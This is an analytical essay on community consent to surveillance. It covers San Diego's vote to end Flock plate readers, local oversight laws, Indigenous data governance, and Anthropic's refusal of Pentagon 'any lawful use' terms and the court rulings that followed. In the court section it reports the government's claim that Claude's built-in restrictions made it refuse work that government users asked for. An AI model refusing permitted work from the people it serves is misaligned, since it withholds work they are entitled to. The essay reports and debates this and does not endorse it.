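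Eleven months later the council reversed itself. In October 2026 another supporter, Stephen Whitburn, withdrew his backing because families feared that the cameras were helping the federal immigration crackdown. On 12 November news broke that police had allegedly used the readers in an internal investigation to track one of their officers and a domestic violence victim. Campillo then changed sides too. The mayor, who had defended the readers in October, said that "safeguards alone are not enough" and that the programme had lost public trust, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS report. On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end the use of Flock. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that the council also voted 5–2 to withdraw permission for the streetlight cameras.

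The yearly review gave the council an occasion for these votes, and the council president moved the hearing up from December. Without the ordinance, opponents would have had to persuade someone to reopen a settled contract. But they had made many of the same arguments in 2023 and lost. The council seems to have been persuaded by fear of federal agents and an embarrassing news story rather than by the board's 15-page analysis.

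### How often oversight bodies refuse

Researchers have found some useful effects of such ordinances but few refusals. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found active oversight in seven places and none in four. Two of the laws were too new to judge, and she could not verify whether the last was working. The four places without active oversight were mostly small, so their police may have had nothing to propose. Only three of the 14 banned the non-disclosure agreements that companies use to keep their products secret.

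In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, the legal scholar Vincent Southerland studied oversight ordinances in Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco. He wants to abolish police surveillance tools, but he credits the ordinances with real gains. Seattle's ordinance revealed that the transport department was tracking phones through their wi-fi signals. In Oakland, the privacy commission discovered a crime-prediction function while reviewing another product, and the council later banned predictive policing. The commission's opposition also ended a plan for private cameras in Chinatown that would have shared footage with the police, and the money went to street lighting instead.

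That last case would not appear in a count of refused applications, because the city withdrew the plan before a final vote. Police may also decide not to propose a tool that they expect to lose. A record of 54 approvals out of 54 therefore understates the effect of San Diego's ordinance, though nobody knows by how much. One Oakland resident credited oversight with reducing uses of devices that imitate phone masts from dozens in 2007 to three since the ordinance passed. But California also began requiring warrants for such devices in 2016, which could explain some of the fall.

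Police failure to follow oversight rules is a bigger problem than the lack of refusals. Oakland's police did not regularly audit their plate readers or report on them to the council each year, so in 2021 the commission recommended banning the readers for two years. Its chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city for withholding information. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* notes that the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to obtain documents from city departments. In New York, the council can only require the police to disclose their tools, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, the campaign group behind *New CCOPS on the Beat*, accuses the department of systematically trying to evade even that duty.

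In all four of Southerland's cities, the council can ignore its advisers without giving a reason. Seattle's advisers asked for the police to keep plate-reader data for 45 days instead of 90, but the council kept the limit at 90.

### Towns that ended Flock contracts and towns that kept them

San Diego appears to be the largest American city to shut down a network of fixed plate readers, but it was not the first. In February 2026, NPR counted at least 30 places that had switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts since the start of 2025. Flock says it works with more than 5,000 police agencies, so those 30 were under 1 per cent of its police customers.

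Most of these places worried about who else could search the data. Austin, Texas, let its contract lapse in June 2025 after residents objected that the data might reach immigration agents. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract that August, when a state audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock then reinstalled some of the cameras, and the city had to order it to remove them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended its contract in December after Flock installed two cameras without the city's knowledge. Cambridge has an oversight law that *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recommends as a model for approving government algorithms.

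Oakland made the opposite choice in December 2025, when its council voted 7–1 for a new two-year contract worth about $2.25 million and added limits on sharing. Police and many business owners said the cameras helped solve robberies and car thefts in a city with too few officers. Denver's council unanimously rejected a contract extension in May 2025, but the mayor kept the cameras running under smaller agreements that did not need council approval.

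Local permission also covers less than it seems to, because police departments can search one another's cameras. In May 2025, an officer in Texas searched cameras across the country, including in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Whatever the officer's motive, residents who had accepted cameras for finding stolen cars had not agreed to this search, and the woman had no vote in their towns. Flock, which supplies the cameras, says each customer controls its own data and chooses whom to share it with. This leaves the decision with the right people only if councils understand the sharing settings and Flock respects them.

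### Collective consent in Indigenous data governance

Indigenous peoples have developed a stronger form of community permission, partly because researchers abused individual consent. In 1990 members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona began giving blood to Arizona State University for what they understood to be diabetes research. The consent form referred more broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, and some results contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining samples.

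Broad consent from each donor could not protect the tribe, because research on some members' blood leads to claims about all of them. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this kind of harm. Under the second principle, Indigenous peoples have the authority to decide how others collect and use data about them. A researcher may therefore need the tribal government's approval as well as each participant's consent, and the tribe can refuse even if some of its members would agree.

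This would give the mosque's congregation a claim that belongs to the group, which European data protection law does not. But a tribe has recognised membership, a government and often a treaty, whereas a congregation has none of these. Even tribal governments do not speak for everyone. Many Indigenous people live in cities far from their nation's institutions, and a member with a rare disease may want her data in a study that her tribe's government has refused. The model works best for groups that already have a fair way to make decisions together.

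### Who can give permission

Most affected communities have no such procedure, so officials often choose who speaks for them. Southerland found that San Francisco's privacy board had eight members, nearly all of them city officials and only one from the public. Berkeley's rules are better because they direct the council to seek a board that reflects the city's mix of race, age and economic status. But a board that represents the whole city will include few of the people its police watch most.

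Community leaders may also disagree with one another. In December 2011, about fifteen Muslim leaders boycotted the New York mayor's interfaith breakfast over the police mapping programme, while others attended. An official who wants approval can usually find someone to give it. Asking several organisations, publishing their disagreements and letting people answer anonymously would make this harder, but would not resolve the disagreements.

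Some disagreements are easier to resolve if the city decides on each use of surveillance separately. It can allow a shopkeeper near a mosque to have a camera without compiling a list of Friday worshippers. If the camera also films everyone entering the mosque, the city has to choose between the shopkeeper's security and the worshippers' privacy, and a shorter retention period or a different camera angle may help more than another vote.

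A local majority has less power to permit surveillance than to refuse it. People can normally consent only for themselves, so if 90 per cent of residents approve a search of the mosque's worshippers, they are mostly giving away other people's privacy. A majority that refuses cameras takes nothing comparable from the worshippers, but residents of a violent street may have a serious complaint if the refusal leaves them without protection they have asked for.

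Young's veto would protect the worshippers, but it could also protect wrongdoers. A congregation's leaders should not be able to stop police from investigating a member suspected of abusing children. A narrower veto would let the group refuse standing surveillance of its members as a group, while police could still get a warrant for a named suspect. A court or legislature would probably decide which groups qualify, so even this veto would depend on institutions the group does not control.

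Some campaigners think it is a mistake to take part in oversight at all. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles argues for dismantling police surveillance instead of building a bureaucracy to supervise it. Southerland accepts that a procedure can give surveillance "a patina of legitimacy", because police can answer any complaint by saying that the community was consulted. San Diego's 54 approvals seemed to be good evidence for this view in December 2025, but the council's decision the following November to end the programme, through the same annual review, is evidence against it.

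A hearing is more than a formality if the people consulted can change the result. They need the facts before the city signs the contract, staff who can check what the police tell them, and a council that must explain itself when it overrides their advice. They also need a remedy when officials ignore the rules. By Fidler's count, only eight of the 14 local laws gave residents even a limited right to sue.

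## When a company refuses a use that the law allows

A supplier can refuse a lawful use of its product before any court or legislature has considered it. Flock, for example, could have declined to sell its plate readers to San Diego, where the council had to vote to end their use. In 2026 an AI company refused to allow the American military a lawful use of its product. The government retaliated, and two courts have since reached different conclusions about whether it was allowed to.

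### What the UN asks of a supplier

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) are the most widely accepted account of what companies owe the people their products affect. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, drafted the principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously. They describe a responsibility to respect human rights that exists "over and above compliance with national laws and regulations protecting human rights", which contradicts the sufficiency thesis as it applies to companies. But the principles are not legally binding, and a company that ignores them often faces only criticism.

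The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, and the UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 1988 that an interference can be arbitrary even if national law allows it.

What a supplier should do depends on its part in the harm. The company that built the city's tool designed it to look up residents by name, so the company contributes to any harm the searches cause. Under the principles, it should stop contributing and help remedy the harm. A company that sells the city a general-purpose language model, which an officer uses to summarise someone's file, may only be linked to the harm through its customer. In that case, it should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the customer does, for example by putting limits in the contract. If it has no leverage and can't get any, it should consider ending the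 relationship, taking into account how severe the harm is and whether leaving would also hurt people.

Both companies should first find out whom their products could harm, consult those people, and report on how they are dealing with the risks. The company behind the city's tool would therefore have to talk to the families around the mosque, even though no law requires the city to.

A company rarely has to break the law to follow the principles, because most surveillance law permits uses without requiring them. If a government orders a company to take part in a violation, the principles give much vaguer advice, which is to honour human rights as far as the company can.

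### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not object at first. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

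That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic would then have been legally required to allow uses it had been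 free to refuse, and would have had only the vaguer advice in the Guiding Principles to follow.

Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk. That morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, had emailed him a draft contract and written that "we are very close here".

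### Three views of what the law settles

Amodei argued that mass domestic surveillance was legal "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. His example was that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can now combine such records automatically for a whole population.

He is right that AI makes old permissions more dangerous, but "only" is too strong. Congress has considered restricting these purchases, and some members defend them on their merits, so the practice is legal partly because some legislators want it to be, not just because the law changes slowly.

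In the negotiations, Anthropic also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A supplier is well placed to know what its product does badly, but it has no special expertise in which kinds of surveillance are compatible with democracy. Amodei's main argument therefore has to persuade people on its own merits.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a memo justifying the designation, Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the department, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty the military faces if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product.

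The department's argument is mainly about who decides. An official could think a lawful surveillance programme is wrong and still want someone answerable to voters, rather than a contractor, to cancel it. This position is reasonable, especially for decisions in battle, but it is less convincing for surveillance at home. An "any lawful use" clause leaves the choice to the executive branch, even where Congress has never considered the use, and the department's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful. The government assured people that the NSA's phone-records programme was lawful, but a federal appeals court later ruled that it was not.

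OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. It agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but said this would not include mass domestic surveillance because the law already forbade it. The contract cited the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws, and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI would also run the models on its own cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees.

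Critics noticed that none of the laws OpenAI cited clearly stops the government from buying data, and that monitoring with a few constraints is not "unconstrained". On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that bars the department from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording addresses the main criticism, but it also suggests that existing law was not enough, because otherwise the contract would not have needed to mention purchased data.

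EFF and other critics still objected to "intentionally", and to an opening phrase that makes the ban "consistent with applicable laws". Suppose the department buys the location records of a million phones to look for a foreign spy, and an analyst has the model list everyone who visited a particular mosque. The department could say it intended to track only the spy and that tracking the worshippers was incidental. OpenAI could answer that the analyst made the list intentionally. The worshippers could hardly enforce the contract, because they aren't parties to it and would probably never hear of the list. Anthropic's ban has a similar weakness, because people can disagree about how much surveillance counts as "mass".

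### What the two courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
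| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Ruling on free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI from any supplier it chose, but she objected to the government punishing Anthropic. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government had since backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude on military systems. Lin also held that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before punishing it. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she made an earlier temporary injunction permanent and refused the government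 even a short delay.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He said the department therefore "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, but Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic remain blocked.

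The judges disagreed about what a "supply chain risk" is. The 2018 statute covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, so the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk for openly enforcing limits the department finds unreasonable.

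The statute partly supports each side. Its list begins with sabotage, which suggests hostile acts, but Congress put "maliciously" before only one item, which suggests that the others don't require malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of what Congress said points to different threats.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

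Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier. Neither court decided whether the surveillance Anthropic refused to support would be lawful, let alone legitimate. When Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must "determine how best to balance the competing risks", he meant the risks of a new military technology, not the risks of watching Americans. If Anthropic wins in the end, it will have shown that the department mistreated a contractor, but the department will still be free to ask another company for the same service.

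### When a refusal becomes a veto

A company can act much faster than a legislature. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans while Congress could not agree on a law about data purchases. Refusing in public can also draw attention to a question that officials would otherwise settle in a private contract. Within four days of Amodei's statement, OpenAI had added language about purchased data to its own terms, probably because so many people were reading them.

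One objection is that nobody elected Amodei, voters can't remove him, and he can change the rules whenever he likes. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought a role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, a few executives could have decided by phone when the government could put Americans under mass surveillance, and the public might never have found out.

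Anthropic's defenders can reply that declining to help is different from giving orders. A locksmith who won't copy a key for the police doesn't control the investigation, because the police can go to another locksmith. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", and if that is true, the company never had a veto over what the department did.

This is a good answer to the charge of usurping power, but it also means that the refusal protected hardly anyone, since Americans are no safer from surveillance if the department can get the same work from a rival. If Claude were the only model that could do the job, the refusal would protect them, but the complaint about unelected executives would be much more serious, because a refusal needs more democratic justification the more it achieves.

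A company can reduce this problem by making its refusal temporary. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until Congress passed a law to regulate it. That leaves the final decision to elected representatives, though if they never pass a law, the company's refusal stands indefinitely.

### Rivals, costs and secrecy

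Amazon also suspended police use of its face recognition that month, and IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Congress passed no law, and although three of the world's largest technology companies had refused, the police could still search for faces by buying access to Clearview.

Refusals might work better if more suppliers joined them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, which suggests that some people at rival companies share its concerns. But the company that agrees to the use gets the contract, so each has a reason not to be the last one still refusing.

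Refusing can also be very expensive. Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that the government's measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the measures. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

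Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. The company in the example sells a search tool to police forces, and would probably go out of business if it turned them away. The companies most involved in surveillance are therefore the least likely to refuse it. The September ruling makes refusal riskier for other companies too, because the majority did not require any sign of bad intent. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

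Even a company that refuses to loosen its rules may not know whether its customer is obeying them. Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce its usage policy by technical means. Training might lead Claude to refuse some requests, but an analyst can ask for a summary of a spreadsheet without mentioning that it lists people at a mosque. The company might learn of the breach only if somebody leaked it.

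In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft learned of this from the report. Its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and in September it cut the unit off from some of its services. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

### Who falls outside the company's rules

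Microsoft's rule protected people in Gaza and the West Bank, whereas Anthropic's ban covered only Americans. Amodei wrote that his company supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", so the ban would not protect a Canadian whose emails the NSA collects. One can defend this choice on the grounds that most governments spy abroad, foreign intelligence can prevent attacks, and a company that objected to all of it would have no defence contracts and so no influence over how the military uses AI. But the Guiding Principles concern human rights, which people have whatever their nationality, so a company that followed them would at least have to examine what its product does to foreigners.

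OpenAI's terms refer to "U.S. persons", which in American surveillance law usually means citizens and permanent residents. If the Department of Homeland Security had accepted the same terms before it began investigating campus protesters in 2025, the ban would have covered Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident, but probably not Rümeysa Öztürk, who was on a student visa.
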